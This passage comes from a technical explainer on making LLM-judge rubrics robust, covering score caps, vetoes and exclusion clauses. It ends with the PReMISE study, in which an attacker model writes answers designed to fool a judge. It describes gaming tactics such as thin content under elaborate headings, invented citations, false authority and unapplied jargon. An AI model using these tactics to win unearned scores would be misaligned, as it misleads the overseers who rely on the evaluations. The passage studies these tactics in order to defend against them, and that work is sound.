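The most important words in the clause about headings are "that add no semantic content". Without them, the judge would have to ignore every list, including the numbered steps for changing a tyre, where the order matters. Roy and colleagues similarly limit the clause in their criterion for complete, executable code. It withholds credit for standard import lines and placeholder comments only if they "do not contribute to functionality". Most working programs need some imports, so a clause against all imports would make little sense.

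The qualified clause is harder to apply. A judge can easily spot a heading, but deciding whether it adds anything takes judgement, and the rubric needed repair because the judge did this poorly. A rubric writer can help by replacing the abstract phrase with a test, such as "Ignore headings if the answer would lose nothing without them," which still requires judgement but gives the judge a specific comparison to make.

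A do-not-reward clause also must not contradict the criterion it is added to, and some criteria explicitly reward form. When Roy and colleagues automatically derived criteria from expert-level questions on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, separate criteria required "clearly labeled section headers", a table for comparisons, and "formal technical terms". The same procedure applied to HelpSteer3, another collection of human preferences, produced a criterion against bullet points unless the user asks for them.

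Adding "do not reward headings" to a criterion that requires headings would create a contradiction, which different judges would probably resolve differently. It would be better to delete the criterion or replace it with the quality that headings should provide, such as making each part of a long answer easy to find.

### Describing a bad answer or showing one

An author can also paste complete graded answers into the prompt, which is called few-shot calibration. Rao and Callison-Burch's software draws these examples from labelled data, three per criterion by default. It balances passes and failures, since a judge shown only failures might fail most answers. A false-positive anchor carries some of that risk, because it describes only failures.

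The measured benefit of full examples is modest. On RiceChem, a set of students' answers to four university chemistry questions, five examples raised a judge's accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7% over 819 yes-or-no decisions. With the examples, the judge corrected 54 wrong decisions but got 32 wrong that it had previously got right. Rao and Callison-Burch don't claim statistical significance, because several decisions concern the same student's answer. The examples and the test answers also come from the same four questions, so the result doesn't show whether examples help beyond new answers to those questions.

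The other test, CHARM-100, consists of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with six criteria each. The effect of removing the examples depended on the judge. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 2.7 points for GPT-5.4-nano, but rose by 2.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance could account for some of these differences.

Huynh, Gomez and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* that representative examples and additional context brought judges' scores closer to people's in essay scoring and instruction following. But Soumik's experiments showed that overall agreement can improve while a judge's preference for markdown stays the same.

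A full example contains more detail than a short description, but by default the software leaves out the explanation that came with the example's verdict, so the judge has to infer why the answer failed. A judge that sees a failed chemistry answer full of jargon might attribute the failure to the jargon, the length or a wrong sign in an equation. An anchor gives the reason in a sentence and can apply to any subject. Full examples therefore seem best for exam questions and other prompt-specific rubrics, where new answers will resemble the old ones, and anchors seem best for policy-level rubrics.

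### When another edit works better

A clause about surface markers helps only if surface markers caused the false accept. Reading the rubric may not be enough to find the cause. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, distinguish nine faults, including subjective language, criteria that combine several requirements, excessive rigidity and "hackability" (openness to gaming). They introduced eight of these faults, one at a time, into 60 rubrics written by human experts and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault. It was right 56.7% of the time, and it recognised only 18% of the unaltered rubrics as sound. A model that only reads a rubric is therefore likely to suggest repairs that the rubric doesn't need. Wrongly graded answers, such as those in the packets described above, are a better place to start looking for the cause.

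Sometimes the judge applies a criterion to the wrong prompt. Suppose an answer to a history question includes a working program that nobody asked for, and the judge gives it credit under a criterion about executable code. The right edit is an applicability gate, a condition that decides whether the criterion applies. Roy and colleagues put "Score 0 if the prompt does not request code" in front of the original criterion. A clause about empty code wouldn't help here, because the code may be excellent.

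That zero doesn't affect a comparison between two answers to the same history question, since both receive it. But it lowers the average score across all criteria for every answer to a prompt that doesn't involve code. Roy and colleagues derived 20 criteria from UltraFeedback, another preference collection, and only about 11.5 of them apply to a typical UltraFeedback prompt. If every criterion had this kind of gate, a perfect answer would average less than 60%.

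Rao and Callison-Burch's "cannot assess" verdict can avoid this, because by default it drops the criterion from the calculation. Their standard prompt limits the verdict to problems such as missing attachments or garbled text, so a rubric author who wants it to cover irrelevant criteria has to add that instruction.

In other cases, a real strength hides a real weakness. A judge may rate an inaccurate answer highly on "Response is helpful, accurate, and safe" because the answer is friendly and full of practical suggestions. A do-not-reward clause wouldn't help here, because the suggestions aren't empty. Decomposition exposes the inaccuracy by splitting the criterion into separate ones for helpfulness, accuracy and safety. If the scores are added, the answer may still get two thirds of the marks unless a cap prevents it.

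Rubric writers can easily miss that a criterion needs splitting. When Aich and colleagues deliberately merged criteria, the remaining criteria looked more relevant to the task, and the effect grew with more merging. A rubric can therefore get worse while its criteria look better on a relevance check.

If judges disagree about what a word means, the best edit is to replace it with something they can look for in the text. For example, Roy and colleagues replace "Shows good reasoning ability" with "Identifies assumptions, derives intermediate steps, and states conclusions that follow from stated premises."

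Attackers can also exploit concrete criteria. One such criterion in the study requires an answer to derive its claims from evidence or known mechanisms. An attacker can appear to meet it by adding citations and the vocabulary of mechanisms while leaving the claims unsupported. Roy and colleagues say this is why attackers fooled their judge more often with concrete criteria than with some vaguer ones. Their solution is to keep the concrete wording and add clauses that close the loophole.

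A criterion can be easy to observe and still reward a surface marker. Rao and Callison-Burch give "cites at least three peer-reviewed sources" as a better wording than "demonstrates excellent research". The count is much easier to apply, but three irrelevant papers would satisfy it. They warn elsewhere against using length or formality as a stand-in for helpfulness, and the same warning applies to citation counts. A safer criterion would describe how the answer uses its sources, for example "Each main claim follows from a finding that the answer reports."

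A criterion may need several edits. The full repair of the code criterion combines the gate with the clause about imports and placeholders, so it covers both unrequested and padded code. For reasoning, Roy and colleagues combine the observable wording with a score cap for steps that contradict a premise. The anchor for appropriate language and terminology rules out needless switches to formal vocabulary and "echoing the prompt's jargon without demonstrating understanding", and another rule limits the mark if the answer is in the wrong language.

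### Testing the wording on three answers

Suppose a company is comparing two versions of its sign-up page, and an employee writes: "We checked the results every day and stopped when version B was ahead with p = 0.04. Should we switch?" The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two versions are equally good. It assumes one planned look at the data. Daily checks give chance many opportunities to put B ahead, so the evidence is weaker than 0.04 suggests. The criterion is "Demonstrates domain expertise", and there are three answers to grade:

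- The jargon answer recommends switching because 0.04 is below 0.05. It mentions heteroskedasticity and Bayesian priors, and gives the titles of two papers on repeated testing, without relating any of this to the sign-up page.
- The plain answer reads: "Not yet. Each daily check gave chance another opportunity to put B ahead. Choose a sample size now, run the test again and look at the result only at the end."
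- The structured answer gives the same advice under the headings "Why the result is weaker than it looks" and "How to repeat the test". It introduces the term "optional stopping", explains it, and summarises one paper that measured the problem.

The table gives the marks to expect from each wording. They are predictions, not test results.

| Wording | Jargon answer | Plain answer | Structured answer |
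|---|---|---|---|
| "Demonstrates domain expertise" | High (false accept) | Middling | High |
| The same, plus "Answers with headings, jargon or citations do not qualify" | Low | Middling | Low (false reject) |
| The same, plus "Do not reward headings, technical terms or citations" | Low | Middling | Uncertain |
| The same, plus the note on undiscussed papers and unapplied terms | Low | Middling | High |
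| Observable definition plus two clauses | Low | High | High |

The clumsiest rule disqualifies headings, jargon and citations. It fails the jargon answer, but also the structured one, whose headings separate the diagnosis from the remedy. "Do not reward headings, technical terms or citations" is milder. A careful judge would still give credit for the explanation, but a less careful one might discount the whole passage because it contains a technical term and a citation.

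The note about papers and terms handles both of these answers correctly, because the structured answer discusses its paper and applies its term. The note does little for the plain answer, however. It describes what expertise isn't, and the judge still has only the word "expertise" to go by when it reads three short sentences without any technical vocabulary. The plain answer needs a better definition:

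> The response identifies the fact or principle that decides the user's question, explains how it applies to the user's situation, and gives advice that follows from it. Citing sources or using technical terms without connecting them to the explanation does not count as expertise. Headings and terminology by themselves neither raise nor lower the score.

The plain answer can now earn credit. The judge still needs enough statistical ability to recognize that the answer depends on the daily checks. Otherwise, a clear, jargon-free explanation of why 0.04 is good enough could pass, and no clause about surface markers would prevent that.

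Good wording doesn't rule out false rejects either. Roy and colleagues use a separate model, the verifier, to decide whether a high-scoring answer is genuine or exploits the criterion. Most of the warning signs in its prompt describe empty or excessive use, such as elaborate headers over thin content. The verifier still flagged 6 of 23 answers that a majority of three human annotators considered genuine. Most of the six were technically correct but looked suspicious in style, as the structured answer might.

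### Limits on length and number

Roy and colleagues limit each repaired criterion to 150 words. The main definition may have up to 60 words and no nested conditions. A criterion may also have one applicability gate and up to two clauses against gaming, each of at most 40 words. It may have up to three numbered parts, without sub-parts, and no topic-specific examples. A maximum-length definition and two maximum-length clauses use 140 words, which leaves ten for a gate. The short gate for code takes nine. The repaired expertise criterion above has 56 words.

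The overall limit exists because every sentence gives the judge one more thing to apply. Huynh and colleagues found that more complex rubrics tended to reduce agreement between judges and people. That supports having a limit, but not 150 words specifically. Twenty criteria of 150 words each add up to 3,000 words if the judge reads them all at once, which is one reason to grade each criterion in a separate call.

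A short main definition keeps the exceptions from obscuring the quality that earns credit. Nested conditions are easy to lose track of, and two judges who agree about an answer can still give it different marks if they follow different branches.

A criterion with more than two clauses can describe bad answers at greater length than good ones. A judge may also assume that a long list of forbidden tricks is complete and treat anything missing from it as acceptable. An author who wants a third clause probably needs to rewrite or split the definition. Forty words are enough for one pattern and its qualification. The clause about headings has 13 words and the note about expertise has 18.

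Gates are risky because a single mistake loses the answer all of the criterion's points. Under the short version of the code gate, a judge might give a correct answer zero because the user asked for a change to existing code rather than new code. The longer version prevents that mistake by covering "code or a code modification". Every additional gate would create more cases where a judge could wrongly give zero.

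Examples tied to one topic don't suit a policy-level rubric, which has to work across topics. An anchor about "papers on repeated testing" would flag the jargon answer but miss the same use of jargon in an answer about contract law. The code criterion gives "# TODO" as an example of a placeholder comment, but its gate already limits the criterion to programming.

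## Score caps: stopping good presentation from making up for a fatal flaw

Clauses and anchors change an answer's mark on a single criterion. When those marks are combined in a weighted sum, an answer that fails on the essential point can still get almost all the marks for the other criteria.

In the earlier example of the customer with the 35-day-old headphones, a ten-point rubric might give 4 points for agreeing with the returns policy, 3 for addressing the question, 2 for being easy to read and 1 for friendliness. The curt but correct refusal misses only the friendliness point and scores 0.9. The answer with the invented 60-day window loses only the 4 policy points and scores 0.6. The judge applied the rubric correctly, including the penalty for the wrong deadline, but the false answer still got more than half marks.

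Giving accuracy a larger weight is a poor remedy. If accuracy is worth 40% of the total, a false answer can still score 0.6. Keeping false answers at 0.2 or below would require a weight of 80%, leaving only 20% to distinguish correct answers from one another. If protecting the customer's privacy is just as essential, it can't also have 80%. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) found no consistent improvement from changing the weighting and hierarchy of the criteria while keeping the criteria themselves and the judge's verdicts fixed. It didn't test caps or vetoes.

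*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how easily an answer can make up for a missing essential. The researchers edited a small model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scored them with a weighted sum. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the score by 0.9 points, no more than paraphrasing an answer changed it. Mentioning a checklist item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points. That gain disappeared when a group of criteria counted only if the answer met all of them.

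### Five rules for the same verdicts

Let $S$ be the weighted sum and $a$ the mark on the core criterion, both from 0 to 1. Let $F$ be 1 if the judge finds the fatal flaw and 0 if it doesn't. The table uses a deduction $\lambda$ of 0.3, a cap $\kappa$ of 0.2 and a minimum core mark $\theta$ of 0.5.

| Rule | Final score | 60-day answer | Correct refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | $S$ | 0.6 | 0.9 |
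| Sum with a deduction | $\max(0,\; S-\lambda F)$ | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Cap | $\min(S,\kappa)$ if $F=1$, otherwise $S$ | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Prerequisite | $\min(S,\kappa)$ if $a<\theta$, otherwise $S$ | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Veto | $S\,(1-F)$ | 0 | 0.9 |

The deduction and the cap give similar scores here, but under the deduction a flawed answer can still earn every secondary point, including those for polish. If the 60-day answer had first come without its friendly greeting, adding the greeting would raise its score from 0.2 to 0.3 under the deduction, while under the cap it would stay at 0.2 whatever else it added.

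A cap depends on one specific flaw, while a prerequisite depends on the score for a whole criterion. An answer with a single false remark in passing might score 4 out of 5 for accuracy, which would satisfy a prerequisite of 3, but the remark would still trigger a cap on false claims.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 programming tasks, combines several of these rules. The score for a code change starts as a weighted sum. If the change lacks an essential property, its score can't exceed a cap, for example 0.60. If it breaks a condition that the project's maintainers would never trade for anything else, such as leaving the existing tests alone, it scores zero.

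### HealthBench's points

HealthBench uses a sum with deductions. Each of its criteria carries between −10 and +10 points, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, and a judge decides for each one whether the answer meets it. With $p_i$ for the points and $z_i$ for the verdict (1 if met, 0 if not), the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i p_i z_i}{\sum_{i:\,p_i>0} p_i}.$$

An answer meets a negative criterion when it commits the fault the criterion describes. Suppose an answer earns 36 of 40 positive points but loses 10 for recommending a dangerous dose. It scores 26/40, or 0.65. With a shorter rubric, an answer that earns 18 of 20 points and makes the same mistake scores 8/20, or 0.4. The patient faces the same danger in both cases, but the error lowers the score by 0.25 with the long rubric and by 0.5 with the short one.

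Accounts of the scheme differ on how it treats negative scores. The pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* raises any negative score to zero. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which says it follows the official protocol, lets a single conversation score below zero. On HealthBench Professional, *InclusionMed* (2026) limits only the final average to the reporting range.

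Raising negative scores to zero reduces how much a very bad answer counts. If one answer scores 0.6 and another −0.4, their average is 0.1, but it becomes 0.3 if the negative score is first raised to zero. *MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for operational planning, keeps its negative scores because raising them to zero would hide the mistakes its negative items are meant to catch. Negative scores also put a harmful answer below a blank one, while a veto gives both the same score.

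In *MoveBench* (2026), which tests sports and health coaching, a judge can enter −10 for an answer that crosses a safety boundary. This score triggers an override instead of being subtracted from the total.

### Caps and prerequisites in words

Roy and colleagues include both their cap and their non-compensation rule in the judge's instructions. They add the cap to a criterion that scores factual accuracy from 1 to 5: "Cap at 2 if any verifiably false claim is present." The non-compensation rule replaces a plain average of sub-criteria. If correctness scores below 3, the judge must "cap total at 2 regardless of other sub-criteria". This rule is a prerequisite, in the table's terms.

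Whether a cap applies to the total score or to a single criterion makes a large difference. Suppose a rubric has twenty criteria, each scored from 1 to 5, and caps accuracy at 2 for a false answer. A false answer that gets 5 for everything else still averages 4.85. Good presentation has made up for the false claim, because the cap limits only one of the twenty scores in the average.

Even with a veto, high scores elsewhere can make up for a fatal flaw. *OG-Rank* (2025), which trains a model to rank clinical orders, scores five aspects of an answer from −3 to 3, and a catastrophic safety failure sets the safety score to −3. The other four scores still count, so if all five had equal weights, an answer with top marks elsewhere would total 9 out of a possible 15.

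A judge can apply a rule about the total score only if it has the total. If each criterion goes to the judge in a separate call, the rule has to go into the code that combines the verdicts.

### When the judge misses the flaw or imagines one

The table of five rules assumed that the judge is always right about the flaw. Now suppose it finds the flaw in the 60-day answer with probability $d$ and wrongly sees one in the correct refusal with probability $q$. To keep the arithmetic simple, the weighted sums stay at 0.6 and 0.9, and only the separate verdict on the flaw varies. With a cap of 0.2, the expected scores are

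$$\text{refusal: } 0.9(1-q)+0.2q = 0.9-0.7q,$$
$$\text{60-day answer: } 0.6(1-d)+0.2d = 0.6-0.4d.$$

The expected gap between them is therefore

$$0.3 + 0.4d - 0.7q.$$

Without the cap, the refusal scores 0.3 higher than the flawed answer. A false alarm lowers the refusal's score by more than a correct detection lowers the flawed answer's, because the refusal starts with the higher score. If the judge finds 70% of the flaws, the cap widens the gap only while $q$, the false alarm rate, is below 0.4.

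A veto replaces 0.2 with zero, and the expected gap becomes

$$0.3 + 0.6d - 0.9q.$$

At $d = 0.7$, the veto helps while $q$ is below about 0.47.

| False alarms ($q$), with $d = 0.7$ | Gap without a cap | Gap with the cap | Gap with the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

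The veto gives a larger average gap than the cap whenever $d$ is larger than $q$, but the average gap doesn't show how often the refusal wins. Without a cap, the refusal beats the 60-day answer every time, 0.9 to 0.6. With the cap, $q = 0.1$ and independent errors, the refusal wins 90% of the time, ties 7% and loses 3%, so the ranking is less reliable even though the average gap has grown from 0.30 to 0.51. The veto produces the same percentages, but when the refusal loses, it loses by 0.6 instead of 0.4.

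The cap improves a ranking only where the weighted sum puts the answers in the wrong order. If the refusal were so terse that it scored 0.5, the weighted sum would always rank the 60-day answer first, while the cap would rank the refusal first 63% of the time. Counting a tie as half a win, the cap improves the ranking overall if more than about 9% of pairs are like this one.

With a pass mark of 0.5 and the original scores, the 60-day answer always passes without the cap and passes 30% of the time with it. The cap also makes the refusal, which would otherwise always pass, fail 10% of the time. This trade-off may be worthwhile when flawed answers are common. But if only 50 of 1,000 answers are flawed, the judge caps 35 of them and 95 of the sound ones, so nearly three quarters of the capped answers are sound.

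Published figures rarely include both $d$ and $q$. Rao and Callison-Burch report that a judge's verdicts on factual accuracy matched the reference labels in 87% of their synthetic chatbot conversations, a figure that combines missed errors with false alarms. Roy and colleagues' check of their verifier allows a rough estimate. The verifier caught 16 of the 19 answers that most annotators considered exploitative and raised false alarms on 6 of the 23 genuine ones. If a judge had the same rates for fatal flaws, $d$ would be 0.84, $q$ would be 0.26 and the expected gap with the cap would be 0.45. The cap would help on average, but it would also wrongly apply to about a quarter of the good answers. With only 42 answers, both rates are uncertain.

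Both probabilities can vary for the same judge. Invented citations often misled the judges that Yin and colleagues tested, so the polish that earns secondary points may also make the flaw harder to find. Measuring $d$ on plainly written false answers could therefore overstate how often the judge catches the flaw in the answers that most need a cap. The calculation above also leaves out the accuracy points that a judge will probably award if it misses the invented deadline.

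### Which flaws are fatal

A flaw is fatal if no other strength could make the answer acceptable. A rubric author can test this by imagining the best possible answer that still contains the flaw. An invented returns window is fatal because even the best answer containing it would be useless to the customer. Ugly layout doesn't belong on the list of fatal flaws, since an otherwise excellent answer would still be acceptable.

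Evaluations differ in which flaws set a score to zero. *The Confident Liar* (2026) gives zero for invented evidence, major contradictions, breaking the assigned role or incoherent text. *GAPS* (2025), a clinical benchmark, sorts errors into four levels of severity. Redundant phrases and other minor faults lower the score, but only an error at the most severe level sets it to zero. This reserves zero for rare cases, although the judge has to tell the most severe errors from those that are merely serious.

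Roy and colleagues' phrase "any verifiably false claim" is very broad. If each claim in an answer has a 1% chance of being false, an answer with 10 claims has about a 10% chance of containing at least one false claim, and an answer with 50 claims has about a 39% chance. The cap would therefore apply mostly to long answers, including many where the false claim is a wrong year in an aside. A narrower wording could be "Cap at 2 if a false claim would change what the user decides or does." The judge would have to assess the effect of each error, but could then cap an answer for an error about the returns window and not for a wrong year in an aside.

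A rubric's writer has to decide separately whether omissions trigger the cap. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) counts harmful statements under medical safety, such as calling an abnormal value normal, and leaves omissions to other criteria. Safety has a weight of 0.167, so an answer that fails only on safety would keep five sixths of the marks. The evaluators record critical safety failures separately so that the average doesn't hide them. This works in a report for human readers, who can look at two numbers, but a filter or a training run usually needs a single score.

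### How low to set the cap

A cap does nothing if it is higher than the scores flawed answers usually get. A cap of 0.60, the example that Vrdoljak and colleagues give, would not change the 60-day answer's score. But they use the cap to give a half-finished program partial credit without letting it score well, and their benchmark has no pass mark, so such a program can't wrongly pass.

When a decision depends on the scores, the cap has to be below the cut-off. The *FineInstructions* filter keeps pairs that score 4 or 5, so a cap at 3 would exclude flawed pairs just as well as a cap at 1.

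In a ranking or a training run, the cap should also be lower than the score of an honest non-answer. Suppose "I'm not sure, please ask the shop" scores 0.3 for being clear and friendly. With a cap of 0.4, the answer with the invented returns window could still score higher, but a cap of 0.2 would put it below the honest one. Lowering the cap to zero adds little in this example and takes more points from a good answer when the judge wrongly flags it.

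### Applying the cap while reading or afterwards

A judge can find a fatal flaw and still fail to apply the cap. *RealMath-Eval*, which compares judges' marks with expert scores on 224 high-school exam answers, contains a case close to this. One student wrote $2\sin 2x$ instead of $\sin 2x$, which spoiled most of the later work. Gemini 3 Pro Preview called this a "Major Error" but still gave the answer 11 marks out of 14, because it credited later steps that followed from the mistake. The expert gave 2. In another case, the judge identified both of the main faults but gave 10 marks where the expert gave 5.

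These are selected examples, and the marking scheme had no explicit cap. They still show that finding an error and deducting the right number of marks for it are separate tasks. Gemini and the experts differed by at least two marks on 64 answers, and the paper attributes 26 of these differences to disagreement about how serious an error was.

Judges have also exceeded simpler limits. *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, a model now well out of date, gave 2.0 points for a question worth at most 1.25. *SaaSBench* (2026) tells its judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the maximum score, then uses code to lower any higher score to that maximum in the rare cases where the judge exceeds it. A conditional cap should be harder to follow than a fixed maximum, because the judge must first decide whether the condition holds.

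No published study seems to have directly tested how often judges apply a cap written in prose. Roy and colleagues' main results are for whole repaired rubrics, which combine caps with other edits. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides the closest evidence, because its rewritten criteria end with failure clauses that the judge applies while reading. Adding a needless high-risk test to an answer lowered the score by an average of 5.8 points with those criteria, compared with 1.4 points when the original criteria were only grouped. The judge evidently responded to the new text, but the rewriting changed more than the clauses, and an average loss can't show how often the judge enforced them.

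A direct test would be easy to run. The judge would report whether the answer has the flaw and, in the same reply, give a score under the written cap. Researchers would then count the answers that the judge flagged but scored above the cap. If the judge enforces the cap in a share $o$ of the cases where it thinks it has found the flaw, the expected gap in the earlier example becomes

$$0.3 + o\,(0.4d - 0.7q).$$

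With $d = 0.7$ and $q = 0.1$, a judge that enforces the cap half the time produces a gap of about 0.41 instead of 0.51.

The judge returns a yes or no on the flaw along with its other verdicts, and code then applies the cap every time, as in *GAPS*. Evaluators can try a different cap without rerunning the judge, see how often the cap applies and read the answers it affected. But a false alarm now triggers the full cap, whereas a judge that set the score itself might have marked the answer down only slightly if it was uncertain about the flaw.

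Requiring evidence may reduce those false alarms. The judge in *MA-Bench* must quote evidence for every item that an answer fails. For the returns question, the rubric could require the judge to quote both the answer's deadline and the policy's before reporting a mismatch. The cap could also apply only when two judges report the flaw. If each judge finds 70% of flaws and wrongly flags 10% of sound answers, and their errors are independent, the pair finds 49% of flaws and wrongly caps 1% of sound answers. Requiring agreement would reduce false alarms much less if the judges tend to make the same mistakes.

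### When many answers tie at the cap

The cap gives every flawed answer whose sum exceeds 0.2 the same score of 0.2. This makes a benchmark worse at telling models apart, particularly if most answers have some flaw, but it doesn't affect a filter that rejects all of those answers anyway. Vrdoljak and colleagues make this argument against pass-or-fail grading of their programming tasks. Four of the models they test earn full credit in only 1.0% to 3.8% of runs, so strict grading would give them all similarly low scores. With partial credit, they score between 32.2% and 40.0%, and one of them is clearly ahead.

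Ties are also a problem in training. If all the answers to a prompt score 0.2, the model can't learn from the scores which was closest to being right. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged all of a prompt's criteria into a single pass-or-fail unit, about two thirds of the groups of answers had the same reward for every answer in the group.

Multiplying a flawed answer's sum by 0.2, instead of capping it at 0.2, would preserve some of the differences between flawed answers. The 60-day answer would score 0.12, and a flawed answer with a sum of 0.9 would score 0.18, still far below any decent correct answer. However, polish would again raise a flawed answer's score, although each secondary point would add only a fifth of its usual value.

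A prerequisite is also unreliable near its threshold. If correctness must score at least 3, one mark can decide whether an otherwise excellent answer gets a total of 4 or 2. Judges aren't consistent enough for that, as Dev and colleagues found when judges re-marked unchanged essays. A yes-or-no question about a specific flaw, such as whether the deadline in the answer matches the policy, should trigger the cap more consistently than a general mark for correctness.

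## An adversarial audit of repaired rubrics: the PReMISE study

Clauses and caps should make a judge harder to fool, and one way to check is to try fooling it before and after the repair. PReMISE, published in May 2026 by Roy and colleagues at Amazon, did this on a large scale. One language model wrote hundreds of answers meant to exploit each criterion, another scored them, and a third classified the high-scoring answers by whether they exploited the criterion.

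The criteria came from four collections of preferences between answers. Three appeared in earlier sections: HelpSteer3, UltraFeedback and the expert-level questions from Chatbot Arena, which the study calls Arena-Expert-5K. The fourth, HH-RLHF, covers helpful and harmless conversation. An AI model supplied the preferences in UltraFeedback, and people supplied those in the other three. For each collection, a language model derived about 20 criteria, such as stating the main conclusion before any explanation. These unrepaired sets are the "original" rubrics below.

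### Counting successful attacks

The attacker, Kimi-K2-Thinking, receives a criterion, a user's prompt and a good reference answer. It has to write an answer that violates the criterion's intent but that a judge would still score at least 7 out of 10. Its instructions rotate through six general approaches, including impressive layout with thin content, false authority and deliberate vagueness. It makes 500 attempts per criterion.

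DeepSeek-V3, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 10 on that criterion alone. Answers that reach 7 go to the verifier, Mistral-Large-3, which labels them "exploiting" or "genuine". The Verified Fool Rate (VFR) is the share of all attempts that pass the judge and that the verifier labels as exploiting. With $J$ for the judge, $V$ for the verifier and $N = 500$,

$$\mathrm{VFR}(r)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[J(p_i,x_i;r)\ge 7\big]\;\mathbf{1}\big[V(p_i,x_i;r)=\text{exploiting}\big].$$

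Each $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If 300 of the 500 answers score 7 or more and the verifier labels 230 of those as exploiting, the VFR is 230/500, or 46%. The other 70 high-scoring answers count as good answers, which the attacker sometimes writes despite its instructions. A rubric's VFR is the average of the VFRs for its criteria.

VFR differs from the false-accept rate because the verifier is instructed to treat a sincere but overrated answer as genuine. If a model misread the shop's policy and offered a 60-day return window, a judge that gave that answer an 8 would have made a false accept, but the verifier might well not count it. VFR also doesn't measure how the judge scores good answers, so a judge that gave every answer zero would have a perfect VFR.

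The verifier is less independent than the study's description suggests. Roy and colleagues say in one place that it doesn't see the judge's score, and in another that it doesn't see the criterion. But the prompt they print includes both the criterion and the fact that an AI judge gave the answer at least 7.

### How the repair loop works

The loop repairs one criterion at a time. It starts with the criterion's current scores and the packet of rightly and wrongly graded answers described earlier. It can make only seven kinds of edits: applicability gates, do-not-reward clauses, score caps, decomposition, observable wording, false-positive anchors and non-compensation rules.

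1. A language model applies each edit on its own, and the loop measures all seven resulting versions.
2. The loop lists combinations of edits up to a chosen size. Seven edits give 21 pairs and 35 triples, so a limit of three edits means 63 possible repairs, counting the single ones.
3. Testing 63 repairs with 500 attacks each would take 31,500 attacks for a single criterion. A language model called the predictor therefore reads the packet and the results of the single edits, writes a version for each combination and estimates its scores. The loop discards versions that exceed the word limits or have no predicted improvement in VFR.
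4. It keeps a fixed number of versions with the largest predicted falls in VFR.
5. It measures these on held-out samples and applies the acceptance rule.
6. From the accepted versions, it keeps those that no other version beats on both VFR and agreement between judges.

The acceptance rule has three conditions:

$$\mathrm{VFR}'<\mathrm{VFR},\qquad \mathrm{Fit}'\ge\mathrm{Fit}-\varepsilon,\qquad \mathrm{Rel}'\ge\mathrm{Rel}-\delta.$$

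A prime marks the repaired version. Fit is how well the scores predict the recorded preferences, Rel is reliability, and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are the losses the user will tolerate. The study reports results for a constrained and an unconstrained setting. The first sets $\delta$ to zero, which should rule out any loss of reliability. The second selects the version with the lowest VFR, regardless of reliability.

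The main measure of reliability is Krippendorff's alpha, $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed among the judges and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Three judges (DeepSeek-V3, Mistral-Large-3 and Qwen3-235B) compare the answers in 500 ordinary preference pairs on each criterion, and large disagreements count for more than small ones. The loop also uses the flip rate, the share of pairs where five runs of one judge don't all give the same verdict. A third measure is how similarly the judge ranks answers when the criterion is paraphrased.

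As an example of the last step, suppose one version has a VFR of 38% and an alpha of 0.53, a second has 33% and 0.50, and a third has 36% and 0.49. The loop drops the third because the second is better on both measures. It keeps the other two because the first has higher agreement and the second is more robust.

### Results on the four datasets

VFR fell on every dataset, and by more when the loop didn't have to protect agreement.

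| Source of the criteria | VFR, original | VFR, constrained | VFR, unconstrained | Alpha, original | Alpha, constrained | Alpha, unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Expert-5K | 48.0% | 36.8% | 26.6% | 0.304 | 0.286 | 0.233 |
| HelpSteer3 | 44.2% | 36.4% | 31.8% | 0.634 | 0.622 | 0.610 |
| HH-RLHF | 54.0% | 38.1% | 32.9% | 0.719 | 0.709 | 0.672 |
| UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 32.9% | 28.2% | 0.469 | 0.458 | 0.438 |
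| Average | 46.4% | 36.0% | 29.9% | 0.531 | 0.519 | 0.488 |

The constrained repair lowered VFR by 6.5 points (UltraFeedback) to 15.9 points (HH-RLHF). If we treat the four datasets as independent repeats of the experiment, the average fall of 10.4 points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 17 points, so luck with one set of criteria is an unlikely explanation. The interval doesn't account for how the results might vary with a different attacker, judge or verifier, because these were the same for all four datasets.

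Even after the constrained repair, more than a third of attacks succeeded, and an attacker who can retry has a better chance. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 96% at a VFR of 46.4% and 89% at 36.0%. The attacker in this study wrote each answer without seeing the judge's score, so one that could learn from its failures might succeed more often.

The alphas are low. Roy and colleagues cite 0.67 as the customary minimum for reliable labels when they assess their human annotators, and only the HH-RLHF criteria reach it. The unconstrained repair gained most on Arena-Expert-5K, where agreement was weakest to begin with and fell the most.

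However, judges can agree closely on a rubric that is easy to fool. The study also audited rubrics from other methods, and Inverse CAI's three HH-RLHF criteria had an alpha of 0.805 but the highest VFR, 68.7%. One of the three favours the answer that is "confident and direct in tone". Judges can easily agree on whether an answer sounds confident, but it is also easy for an attacker to write one that does. Alpha also comes from comparisons of ordinary answers, so a stable alpha is no evidence that a second judge would resist the attacks the first one resisted.

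### Agreement fell despite the limit

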